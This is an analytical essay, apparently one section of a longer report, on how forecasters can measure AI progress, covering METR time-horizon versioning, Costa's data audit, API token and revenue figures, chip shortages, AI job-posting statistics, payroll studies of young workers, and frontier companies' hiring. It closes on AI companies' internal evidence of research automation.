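Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones and ended up auditing the public data instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems, 27 of them closed and 35 open-weight, with evidence up to 12 August 2026. Costa wanted to relate training compute to capability, which requires both figures for the same system. The two sets of data barely overlap:

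| | Compute and horizon | Compute only | Horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed systems | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open-weight systems | 0 | 35 | 0 |

Training compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026. The gaps depend on which companies disclose compute and when, so a curve fitted to the seven complete cases would mostly describe an earlier period, and no statistical method can recover the recent relationship from those cases alone. Whitfill and colleagues, whose forecasts of the horizon under slower compute growth appear above, had to reconstruct OpenAI's compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's spending estimates, with some guesswork about which chips it used.

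The empty open-weight cell overstates the problem because Costa took horizons only from version 1.1. METR had published estimates for several open-weight models under version 1.0, including DeepSeek-V3 and R1, so a researcher willing to mix versions could find more than seven pairs.

Mixing versions has its own cost, as Costa's next test shows. For seven systems with horizons in both versions, Costa fitted a straight line to the base-2 logarithms of the new horizons against those of the old ones:

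log₂(new horizon) = a + 1.206 × log₂(old horizon)

A slope of 1.206 means that each doubling in version 1.0 becomes 1.206 doublings in version 1.1. If METR had only made every horizon longer by the same 30%, the slope would have been 1. A trend that doubled every seven months on the old test would double every 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the models. Anyone who combines old and new figures in one chart could mistake part of that difference for faster progress.

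The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.021 to 1.390, which corresponds to doubling times from 6.9 to 5.0 months, and leaving out one system at a time gives slopes between 1.126 and 1.275. Costa also treated the old horizons as exact. Random errors in them would flatten the fitted line, so the true slope could be steeper. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would require about 31 systems measured on both versions.

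The result was even less settled for two knowledge tests, MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. Across six systems, the slope was 0.976 on a logit scale, 1.312 on plain percentages and 1.984 on a logarithmic scale. Whether MMLU-Pro spreads the systems further apart than MMLU therefore depends on the scale, which the analyst chooses before looking at the data.

Costa found that 52 of the record's 71 substantive measurements (73%) came from METR and only six came from peer-reviewed publications. Sixteen sources contributed, but by a standard index of concentration they were equivalent to fewer than two sources of equal size. METR's share is probably inflated. Its 52 measurements are exactly twice the 26 systems with a METR horizon, so Costa appears to have counted the 50% and 80% horizons separately, although both come from the same test runs. Counting each system once would lower METR's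 share to 58%.

The audit is a preprint by one author, who selected the systems partly for a compute analysis that later failed and lists four known releases that the sample omits. Its percentages describe that sample, not all evidence about AI. But the missing compute figures are easy to confirm, and the slope of 1.206 is a good reason to treat versions 1.0 and 1.1 as different measures until more models have been tested on both.

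### Relying on one organisation

METR's 52 measurements are not independent, because they share tasks, human times and a method of analysis. One mistake can therefore affect all of them, as the regularization error did. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* copies its figures directly from METR, so finding the same trend there does not independently confirm it.

Outsiders can check much of METR's work because it publishes its analysis code and data, which Fithian and ErnestScribbler both used to rework the estimates. They could not check what the estimates would be with different tasks or different professionals. That would take another organisation with the money to hire people for thousands of hours.

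METR also depends on AI companies for access to some models and information. It evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement, and it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. A year later, METR did a separate study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions and say that redactions had occurred. Neither case suggests that a company altered a time horizon, but readers can't check evidence that is withheld, and METR is in a weaker position than the CDC was with flu because it needs the cooperation of the companies it evaluates.

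Forecasters should give METR's results the weight of one good source, however many points its chart has. Each figure should be reported with its version number and success rate, and a trend should use a single version wherever possible. Costa recommends that evaluators run the same models, covering the whole range of ability, on every version of a test, and that several laboratories repeat the measurements. Until that happens, the closest available independent check is a combined benchmark score such as the ECI. It uses different tests but also leans towards mathematics and programming, so both measures could miss the same slowdown in work that is hard to grade.

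## API usage and revenue

The ECI and METR's time horizon measure what models can do in tests. Usage and revenue measure how much work customers give the models and how much they pay for it. A customer who pays for every request has good reason to stop if the answers are useless, so a growing bill is some evidence that a model can do the work. But customers also use more AI when prices fall, when their managers tell them to, and when the provider gets enough chips to serve them.

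### What the figures count

Businesses mostly reach models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The provider counts the tokens in each request and reply, and usually charges for both. Most tokens are input, so a token count mostly measures how much text models read. Epoch AI assumes 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens in general use, and 25,000 for coding agents, which have to read files and their own earlier steps before they write anything.

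Google publishes two token counts that are easy to confuse. The larger one covers all its products. In his *I/O 2026* speech, Google's chief executive put it at 9.7 trillion tokens a month in spring 2024, about 480 trillion in spring 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026 (Pichai, 2026). He called tokens a "great proxy" for the scale of adoption, which is a weaker claim than saying they track capability. The total presumably includes the AI summaries in Google's search results, which reach more than 2.5 billion people a month. The count would then rise if Google showed summaries on more searches, even if nobody had asked for them. Google Flu Trends was similarly vulnerable to engineers' changes to the search engine.

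The smaller count covers only what Google (2025) described as "direct API use by our customers". Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that it rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later, about 4.6 times as many. In May 2026 it was around 19 billion a minute, roughly a quarter of Google's total.

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models from more than 60 providers. Its weekly data are unusually detailed, and Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) used them to show that traffic to the leading vendors rose 11.1-fold in the year to April 2026. OpenRouter's *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens, calls its data representative. That seems doubtful, because a marketplace attracts developers who want to compare prices and switch models,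 while a large company can sign a contract with one provider. According to Empirical Economics of AI, 52% of open-source model use in the study was roleplay. OpenRouter is also small. *State of AI* put its traffic at just over 1 trillion tokens a day, when OpenAI's API alone handled about 8.6 trillion. By May 2026 OpenRouter had passed 3 trillion a day, according to Sacra's *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy* (2026).

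AI companies and reporters often quote revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. They usually multiply the latest month's revenue by 12, so a company that took in $1 billion in March has a run rate of $12 billion. The figure is more current than a year's actual revenue, but it assumes that revenue will stay at March's level for another eleven months.

The table shows roughly how much of the market each source covers. The token shares use an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View, quoted by Epoch AI, that all providers together processed about 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter.

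| Source | Size | Rough share |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month | A quarter of the world's tokens |
| Google's API | 19 billion tokens a minute | 6% of the world's tokens |
| OpenRouter | 3 trillion tokens a day | Under 1% of the world's tokens |
| Anthropic's revenue | $65 billion annualized | Just over half the revenue of eight AI companies |

Elliot Stewart's October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, compares the revenue of Anthropic, OpenAI (at $40 billion) and six leading Chinese companies. It leaves out Google, which doesn't report revenue for its Gemini app.

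Token counts and revenue can give opposite impressions of who is ahead. By July 2026, Chinese models accounted for more than half of OpenRouter's tokens, yet the six Chinese companies together earned about a tenth as much as Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Codesota, some vendors' tokens cost 10 to 30 times as much as others'.

### Users, tasks and tokens per task

A token total is a product of three quantities:

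tokens = users × tasks per user × tokens per task

Suppose a provider's traffic grows tenfold in a year because it has 1.6 times as many users, each user sets 2.5 times as many tasks, and each task takes 2.5 times as many tokens (1.6 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 10). On a logarithmic scale, the increase in users accounts for about a fifth of the growth, while tasks per user and tokens per task account for about two fifths each.

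The number of users is the weakest indicator of capability, because it rises with publicity, free trials and a new button in a product people already have. Tasks per user is more informative, because people who get good results tend to come back with more work, though they also come back when the price drops. If publicity explains all the growth in users, and better models explain half of the growth in the other two factors on a logarithmic scale, then capability contributed a factor of 2.5 and everything else a factor of 4. The token total would be the same if capability had contributed a factor of 4 and everything else a factor of 2.5.

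Tokens per task looks like the best candidate, since longer jobs need more tokens and only capable models can finish them. But it can also move the wrong way. An agent typically re-reads its whole history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to that history, then over n steps the agent reads

1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens

which is 55,000 for ten steps and 210,000 for twenty. A better model that finishes the twenty-step job in twelve steps reads only 78,000. The improvement cuts the token count by 63%, while a worse model that goes round in circles pushes it up.

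Real data rarely allow a full breakdown. Google's Gemini app went from 400 million monthly users to more than 900 million between May 2025 and May 2026, and Pichai says daily requests grew more than sevenfold, so the average user made over three times as many requests. Some of that increase may come from people trusting the app with more of their work, and some certainly comes from people making pictures, since Google's image models had produced more than 50 billion.

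XAGI Labs' *OpenRouter's State of AI* reports that inputs on OpenRouter quadrupled in length during 2025 and outputs tripled, mainly because of programming. Traffic grew 11-fold over a slightly different twelve-month period, which implies that the number of requests nearly tripled. Programming prompts average more than 20,000 tokens, so the overall average rises when developers send more code and less chat, even if the models stay the same. But developers probably sent more code because models had become better at it, so the length of requests does indirectly reflect capability.

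Retention may be a better signal of capability than volume. The OpenRouter study found that some early groups of users stayed with a model for a long time, while those who arrived later soon left, possibly because the early users had a job that no previous model could do. A forecaster could watch for such groups after each release, since people who try a new model out of curiosity don't usually keep using it for months.

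### When chips run short

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing about 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand per unit of capacity nearly triples every year.

The capacity estimate is more solid than the demand estimate. To make it, Epoch AI calculated how fast the world's supply of the newest Nvidia chips could run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model. It based the calculation on the time the chips need for arithmetic and for moving data, and adjusted the result to fit 111 real test runs. The chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on the length of the requests. Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. There was plenty of capacity for short questions but possibly too little for long coding sessions.

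Epoch AI used the number of tokens processed by Google and by the industry as a whole as proxies for growth in demand. Google's own figures show only about 6.7-fold growth in the year to May 2026, which is still twice the growth in capacity. Using these proxies also poses a logical problem, because providers can process only as many tokens as their chips allow. Token counts can outgrow capacity for a while if chips were idle, if companies move chips over from other work, or if providers switch to smaller models that produce more tokens per chip, but they can't do so forever. Epoch AI says that its proxies are imperfect and that it doesn't know the size of the models processing the tokens.

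Once chips run short, usage stops tracking demand. In the simplest case,

usage = the smaller of demand and capacity

Suppose that capacity starts out at twice demand (an invented figure) and both grow at Epoch AI's rates.

| | Demand | Capacity | Usage | Growth in usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 1 | – |
| After one year | 10 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8-fold |
| After two years | 100 | 23 | 23 | 3.4-fold |

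A forecaster who looked only at usage would report that growth had halved in the second year, even though demand had not slowed. The forecaster could just as easily overestimate progress, because usage jumps when a new data center opens, whether or not the models have improved.

Limited supply seems to have held back Google's API growth in 2026. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) told investors that "we continue to be supply constrained". Google's API traffic grew 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter, and the world's capacity to run agents grew by the same factor in the year to mid-2026. The exact match must be partly luck, since Google owns only some of the chips that provide this capacity, but similar growth is what one would expect if the supply of chips were limiting API traffic.

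AI companies have often responded to shortages by rationing usage rather than raising prices, which would have revealed the demand that volume conceals. Anthropic reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times, and subscribers pay a flat monthly fee however badly they want more. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans says that the price of a token must lie between what it costs the seller and what it is worth to the buyer, and that nobody knows where either will settle. He also attributes the shortage of early 2026 to essentially one use, software development. If so, the surge in demand shows that models had become good enough for programmers to want them badly, but it is little evidence of how useful they were for other work.

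### Cheaper tokens and wasted tokens

Prices fell quickly over the same years. Roodman and Emberson, whose study Elliot Stewart summarizes, found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter for three years. At that rate, the same work costs about 8% as much after a year, since (1 − 0.47)⁴ ≈ 0.08. This is real progress in efficiency, but it doesn't make the best models more capable, and it can raise token counts enormously. A company that couldn't afford to have a model read every customer email last year can do so this year with a model that is no better.

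Customers' bills fall more slowly than the price of a given level of capability, because many customers move to a better model instead of keeping the old one at a lower price. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at between a quarter and a sixth of GPT-4's launch price, and Anthropic offered Claude 3.5 Sonnet at half the price of Claude 2.

OpenRouter's recent figures show token traffic growing faster than revenue as developers move to cheaper models, but the figures need careful reading. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) reports that traffic nearly tripled after March as developers moved to Chinese models, while revenue per token fell by about 60%. Together, those changes would raise revenue by only about 20%, but Sacra, the research firm that published the piece, estimated that OpenRouter's annualized revenue rose from $50 million in March to $140 million in July. The tripling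 may have started in May instead. Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* puts traffic at about 250 trillion tokens a month, or 8 trillion a day, up from 3 trillion a day in May and 1 trillion in February. An eightfold rise since February, with revenue per token down 60%, would fit the revenue estimate fairly well.

Usage is also subject to Goodhart's law. Once employers began to treat token use as a sign that staff were embracing AI, some employees competed to use more, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". An employee can raise their total by having an agent rewrite the same file all night, but those tokens don't reflect work that anybody needed.

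It is hard to tell how much of the total is waste. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 23 million per person per day. Those 60 trillion tokens are less than half a percent of the world's total, so the total would hardly change even if all of them were wasted. But they equal about 7% of the traffic through Google's API in May, and business use is the part of the market that forecasters most want to measure.

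Waste also makes a slowdown in token growth an unreliable sign of capability. Pichai said in May that many companies had already used up their token budgets for the year, and Asplund refers to "the end of tokenmaxxing". If finance departments now cut wasteful use, token growth will slow with no change in what models can do.

### Anthropic's revenue in 2026

Companies can't inflate revenue as easily as employees can inflate token counts. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. Epoch AI noted that tripling every quarter would mean growth of about 80-fold a year, and that this pace was almost certainly unsustainable.

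The actual quarterly revenue, which Anthropic disclosed before its stock-market listing, is a separate series from the run rate. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives $11.6 billion for the second quarter and $17 billion for the third. The third quarter averaged $5.7 billion a month, while a run rate of $30 billion means about $2.5 billion a month. Comparing the $17 billion directly with the $30 billion would therefore make it look as though business had nearly halved when it had more than doubled.

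Quarterly revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Sustained for a year, the second-quarter rate would multiply revenue by 35, and the third-quarter rate by less than five.

Part of the drop comes from comparing quarterly totals. Nolan's figures imply revenue of about $4.8 billion in the first quarter, probably earned mostly towards the end. If sales had stayed at March's $2.5 billion a month, second-quarter revenue would still have been $7.5 billion, 58% more than in the first. So a good part of the 144% was growth from before the second quarter began, and the slowdown was earlier and gentler than the two percentages suggest.

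Lower prices explain a little more. Anthropic said that price reductions and discounts had reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Adding that back gives growth of 52% instead of 47%, but this overstates the effect of the price cuts, because some customers would have bought less at the old prices.

A shortage of chips could explain much of the rest. Growth of 47% a quarter is about 4.6-fold a year, not far above the fourfold a year that Josh You reported for Anthropic's spending on computing. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on computing power bought under short-term commitments at much higher prices. Companies usually pay extra for capacity at short notice only when customers are waiting for it.

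Demand may also have weakened, perhaps because customers trimmed waste or moved to rivals. Market shares can change quickly. Rijo quotes Comscore's estimate that ChatGPT's share of American prompts fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. And if Evans is right that software development is a fairly small field, the first rush of programmers could have been ending.

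A slowdown in AI progress is the explanation with the least support. Anthropic's growth rate rose and fell enormously within a year, while the highest ECI score kept rising by close to 14 points a year, with the newest models somewhat above that trend. Revenue probably surged because steady progress made coding agents good enough that programmers would pay to hand over whole jobs to them. Revenue is good evidence that models have crossed a threshold like this, but it doesn't reliably show how fast they were improving before or after.

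### Extending the line to the whole economy

Some forecasters extrapolate AI revenue to the date when it would equal most of the world economy, and treat that date as a rough forecast of when AI will be able to do most human work. Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualized revenue of about $105 billion in October 2026, or roughly a thousandth of the world economy. If revenue grows by a factor of g each year, a thousandfold rise takes ln 1,000 ÷ ln g years.

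| Growth per year | Basis | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Nvidia's AI sales since the surge of 2023 | 13.0 | 2039 |
| 2-fold | Illustration | 10.0 | 2036 |
| 3-fold | Illustration | 6.3 | 2033 |
| 4.6-fold | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 4.5 | 2031 |
| 12-fold | Anthropic, year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.8 | 2029 |

Proponents of the method argue that revenue is much harder to game than a benchmark because customers have to pay. They also like that revenue has a natural ceiling, the size of the economy, which is roughly known, whereas nobody knows which ECI score or time horizon would correspond to an AI that can do most jobs.

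The table shows that the answer depends almost entirely on the growth rate, which in turn depends on the company and period chosen. Critics add that successful startups normally grow more slowly as they get bigger. No company has ever kept growing until it took over the world economy, so a forecast based on past startups would predict that this never happens. To expect anything else of AI companies, a forecaster needs some reason to think their products will keep getting much better, which is the question about capability that revenue was supposed to answer.

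Most companies find one successful product and then slow down, so a company whose revenue still more than doubles every year at around $100 billion is probably releasing new products that are much more useful than its old ones. Unusually long growth would therefore still be evidence of continuing progress, even if the trend shouldn't be extrapolated indefinitely. Anthropic, with $17 billion in quarterly revenue and growth well above that pace, is nearing the size at which this can be checked.

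Revenue also lags capability because developers can't sell a model until they release it as a product. Google called Gemini 4 Carbon its strongest frontier model when it announced it in October 2026, but at first restricted access to a group of trusted cyber defenders, so hardly any customers could pay for the added capability.

Sellers may not keep much of the value either. Evans compares tokens with mobile data, where traffic rose by several orders of magnitude over twenty years while most of the profit went to companies that built on top of the networks. Evans expects the same to happen with AI models unless something changes. In that case, sellers could earn a small share of the world's income even if AI did a large share of its work, and the extrapolated date would be far too late.

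Fogelson and colleagues call revenue from AI systems "a singularly important metric of AI capabilities" because training compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the expense. By this argument, revenue helps predict how much computing power companies can afford for their next models, even though it lags the capabilities of today's models. Anthropic's commitments for future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, total about $895 billion, or 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

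## Job postings

Job postings appear daily and anyone can read them, so forecasters can follow them almost in real time. But "AI job postings" can mean any employer's postings that mention AI, postings for work that AI might take over, or postings at frontier AI companies. Better AI will probably increase mentions of AI, but it could raise or lower demand for the work it can do. Hiring at frontier companies may depend more on their sales plans than on what their models can do.

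### How Indeed and Lightcast count AI jobs

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the large job site Indeed, searches the site's postings for AI keywords. It has used a list of 591 keywords, including "deep learning" and "vibe coding", and counts a posting if it contains at least one. It publishes the share of all postings that match, averaged over seven days.

Lightcast, a labour-market data company, gathers job advertisements from company careers pages, job boards and aggregator sites. According to CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, it tags them with federal occupation codes and skills from its own list. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) explains that an advertisement counts as an AI job if it lists at least one AI skill, and that Lightcast updates the list of AI skills every year.

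Lightcast put the share of US job postings that mention AI at 2.56% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Indeed Hiring Lab reports that Indeed's figure was 4.2% in December 2025 and had reached 5.9% by June 2026. The two are hard to compare because Lightcast's figure covers a whole year and the companies search for different words.

Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2025* put the share of American job advertisements asking for AI skills at about 1.8% in 2024, which suggests that the share grew by about 40% from 2024 to 2025. Part of that rise may come from a group of AI agent skills that Lightcast added in the meantime. Those skills appeared in 0.23% of American advertisements in 2025, so the addition alone can explain at most a third of the rise. Lightcast also revises its historical counts, which can distort a backtest.

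Updating the list of search terms is better than leaving it alone. Lightcast's *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs* reports that advertisements mentioning "ChatGPT" and "chatbot" became less common while those mentioning agents surged. A list last updated in 2023 would have missed much of the new demand. But analysts add a term once it becomes popular, so fashion can affect the count through both the choice of search terms and the wording of the advertisements.

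### What employers mean by "AI"

Indeed's researchers analysed the words around each mention of AI in several hundred thousand advertisements from July 2024 to June 2025. In 52% of the advertisements, the mention was about building AI or using it directly. About 14% mentioned AI because the employer used it to recruit people, and roughly a quarter used phrases that gave no clear context, such as "we are an AI-first company". In food preparation, 95% of the mentions were about recruiting tools. Nearly three quarters of all the advertisements used the plain term "AI", and only 2% named ChatGPT.

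A disclosure law can raise the share of job advertisements that mention AI without any change in the work. Since January 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 employees have had to state in their advertisements whether they use AI to screen or select applicants. The share of Ontario advertisements mentioning AI rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. *Ontario* (Wilson, 2026) reports a rise in all 48 occupations that Indeed tracks. In the rest of Canada, the share rose from 4% to 12%, partly because national employers used the same wording everywhere. Removing Ontario from the data would therefore still leave the Canadian series distorted.

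Fashion can have a similar effect without a law. Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)* cites data from the job site SEEK showing that mentions of Claude rose 274% in one quarter of 2026. No measure of capability grew nearly fourfold in those three months, though employers may have had good reasons to ask for experience with Claude.

### A peak before ChatGPT

On Indeed, the share of US job postings mentioning AI peaked at 3.3% in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's launch. It then fell to a low in 2023 and had recovered only to 2% by the end of February 2024, according to HR Dive. Indeed Hiring Lab attributes the early peak to machine-learning and data roles, which employers then cut back along with other hiring. From mid-2023, demand for generative AI skills pushed the share up again.

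This share was falling both when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, one of the largest advances of the period, and when it released the model. Indeed's *Beyond the Headlines* shows that the share was still below its 2022 peak in June 2025. It then rose quickly. If that rise was a response to the reasoning models of late 2024, it came most of a year after them. One fall and one recovery can't establish a regular lag, but they don't support the idea that the share leads capability.

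Part of the fall came from a change in the mix of jobs. Employers mention AI most often in postings for technology jobs, so when technology hiring shrinks, the overall share falls even if technology employers don't change their advertisements. This can't be the whole explanation, because the AI share within software development also fell from early 2022 until summer 2023. The software share was almost back at its peak by February 2024, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2024), while the share across all jobs was still far below its peak.

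The share also depends on how many advertisements there are in total. In early 2022 there were about 1.6 times as many as before the pandemic, and at the end of 2025 about 1.06 times. Taking the pre-pandemic total as 100, the number that mentioned AI was roughly

160 × 3.3% ≈ 5.3 in early 2022

106 × 4.2% ≈ 4.5 in December 2025

101 × 5.9% ≈ 6.0 in June 2026

AI's share of job postings reached a record in December 2025, although there were fewer AI postings than in early 2022. The number of AI postings probably did not pass its earlier peak until 2026. Forecasters should track both the number and the share, because a weak economy can raise the share by reducing other hiring.

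### Young workers in exposed occupations

Other researchers look for the effects of AI in the occupations whose tasks it can do. In the best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) update work they first released in August 2025. They use monthly records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They divide occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do, and compare employment in the groups for workers of different ages.

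Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The main result compares those changes:

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The same measure was 15% with data to July 2025. The first versions of the study emphasized estimates of 13% and then 16%, but these adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so they are not directly comparable with the 15% and 19% figures.

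Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%. The decline among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Occupations where people mostly use AI to assist their own work showed no similar decline.

### Interest rates and the hiring boom

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, just as the post-pandemic hiring boom was ending. A tax change that year also stopped companies from deducting software development costs immediately. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, a 2026 paper that reviews this literature, describes the central objection that AI-exposed occupations may also be the ones most sensitive to the economy, in which case employers could have cut the same jobs without AI.

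The strongest evidence for this view comes from job postings. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) compares Lightcast postings since 2018 for occupations more and less exposed to AI. Postings for the more exposed occupations fell relative to the rest, but the decline began before ChatGPT's release, showed no clear break afterwards and levelled off after 2023. Within the more exposed occupations, junior and senior postings moved broadly in parallel.

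Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for that sensitivity changes their estimate for young workers in the most exposed group only from −17.9 to −17.8 percentage points relative to the least exposed. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms or computer occupations.

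The adjustment may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work, because its measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. The continued widening of the gap is a better argument than the adjustment. In the payroll data, exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. A return to normal after the pandemic would explain about 13 points of that loss, but not the other 17.

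Education is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimate to about −9 points, and in a second sample the estimate shrinks from −19 to −6 and is no longer statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge taught in formal education. That is plausible, but a decline in the graduate job market unrelated to AI would produce the same pattern.

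The size of the effect outside ADP's customers is also uncertain. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large government survey, and the confidence interval for the survey estimate included zero. AI probably contributed to the fall in entry-level hiring, but it isn't yet clear from the evidence how much.

### Payrolls are not postings

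The payroll study measures how many people have jobs, while the New York Fed's analysis measures job postings, which show an intention to hire. Suppose an employer has 100 young workers, 30% of them leave or grow too old for the category each year, and it normally hires 30 replacements. If it hires only 20 a year, hiring falls by a third at once, but the number of young workers falls to 90 after one year and 83 after two. Postings can therefore fall early and then level off while employment keeps declining, so the two studies contradict each other less than they seem to.

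Brynjolfsson and colleagues define inexperience by workers' ages, while the New York Fed uses Lightcast's "junior" and "senior" labels. If an employer kept advertising junior jobs but started filling them with 30-year-olds, the change would show up only in the age data.

Some job advertisements have no real vacancy behind them, because an employer may want to collect applications for later or look as if it is growing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Wiles and Horton suggesting that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them. Better AI could then raise the number of postings without creating any jobs. Payroll data avoid this problem, but they come out later and cover only the payroll company's customers.

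Neither measure has tracked capability well. The employment gap grew by about 0.47 points a month for 32 months, reaching 15%, and then by about 0.36 points a month for 11 months, adding another 4 points. It did not widen faster after capability sped up in late 2024, although employers may need more time to react. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which updates its exposure scores with each generation of AI, finds the decline in office support and customer service, not in the technical occupations where capability advanced most.

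### When better AI means more hiring

Even a job market that responded immediately to AI would be hard to interpret, because the number of workers an employer needs is

workers = work demanded ÷ output per worker

The same improvement in AI can increase or reduce hiring, depending on how much more software customers order. Suppose AI lets each programmer produce 25% more and software becomes cheaper. If customers order 10% more software, employers need 12% fewer programmers (1.10/1.25 = 0.88). If they order 50% more, employers need 20% more programmers (1.50/1.25 = 1.20).

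Software job postings have partly recovered from their earlier fall. In June 2026, software postings on Indeed were still about 27% below their pre-pandemic level. In April, however, they had been 14% higher than a year earlier, and more than 47% of them mentioned AI, according to Fortune (2026). Indeed Hiring Lab found that senior roles made up 71% of the net increase in the year to May 2026 and roles with AI in the title made up 37%, with some overlap. It concluded that the relationship between AI exposure and postings "appears to be flipping, from job destruction to job creation". A forecaster who treated falling software postings as a sign of better AI would have taken the rebound to mean that AI was getting worse, although the ECI record rose steeply that year.

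### What frontier companies advertise

Frontier AI companies keep their plans private, but they have to describe the people they want to hire. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) covers the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Sales and related work had grown in a year from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Many of the new roles were for engineers who help customers use AI, which suggests customers were struggling to get full value from the models they already had.

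Postings for computing and training roles are more informative about future models. OpenAI had 21 openings for designing its own chips. Anthropic had none, but it was recruiting people to oversee data centers built by partners. Such postings can appear a year or more before the data centers are ready to train a model. Anthropic was also hiring for a team that builds realistic environments for training agents on long tasks. Models completed longer tasks later that year, but METR's trend already implied they would, so the posting added little to a persistence baseline.

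*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers six Chinese companies. ByteDance wanted engineers to run models on Nvidia chips, but also gave priority to applicants who knew Chinese alternatives. DeepSeek was recruiting for a data center in Inner Mongolia. The postings show which chips and sites a company is interested in but not how much computing power it has, which matters more for capability. What they showed about the companies' businesses did agree with financial reports. For example, MiniMax advertised jobs in about a dozen cities outside mainland China and earned 73% of its 2025 revenue abroad.

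Both analyses are snapshots, and neither tests whether earlier advertisements predicted later models. One listing can lead to ten hires or none, and it doesn't show whether the company is building a new team or replacing people who left a large one. Research can also become a smaller share of openings without any cut in research hiring. If a company keeps 50 research openings while its other openings grow from 350 to 650, the research share falls from 12.5% to about 7%.

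A real fall in research openings would also be hard to interpret. The company might have run short of money or promising ideas, or it might need fewer new researchers because its AI systems had taken over part of their work. A forecaster would need evidence from inside the company to tell which.

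## AI companies' internal measures of research automation

AI companies can test a new model months before anyone outside can, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, so the earliest evidence of a new capability is nearly always private. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish some of this evidence, including estimates of the share of their own research that AI was doing.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

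On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. OpenAI's chart, published two weeks earlier, also included an unreleased model.

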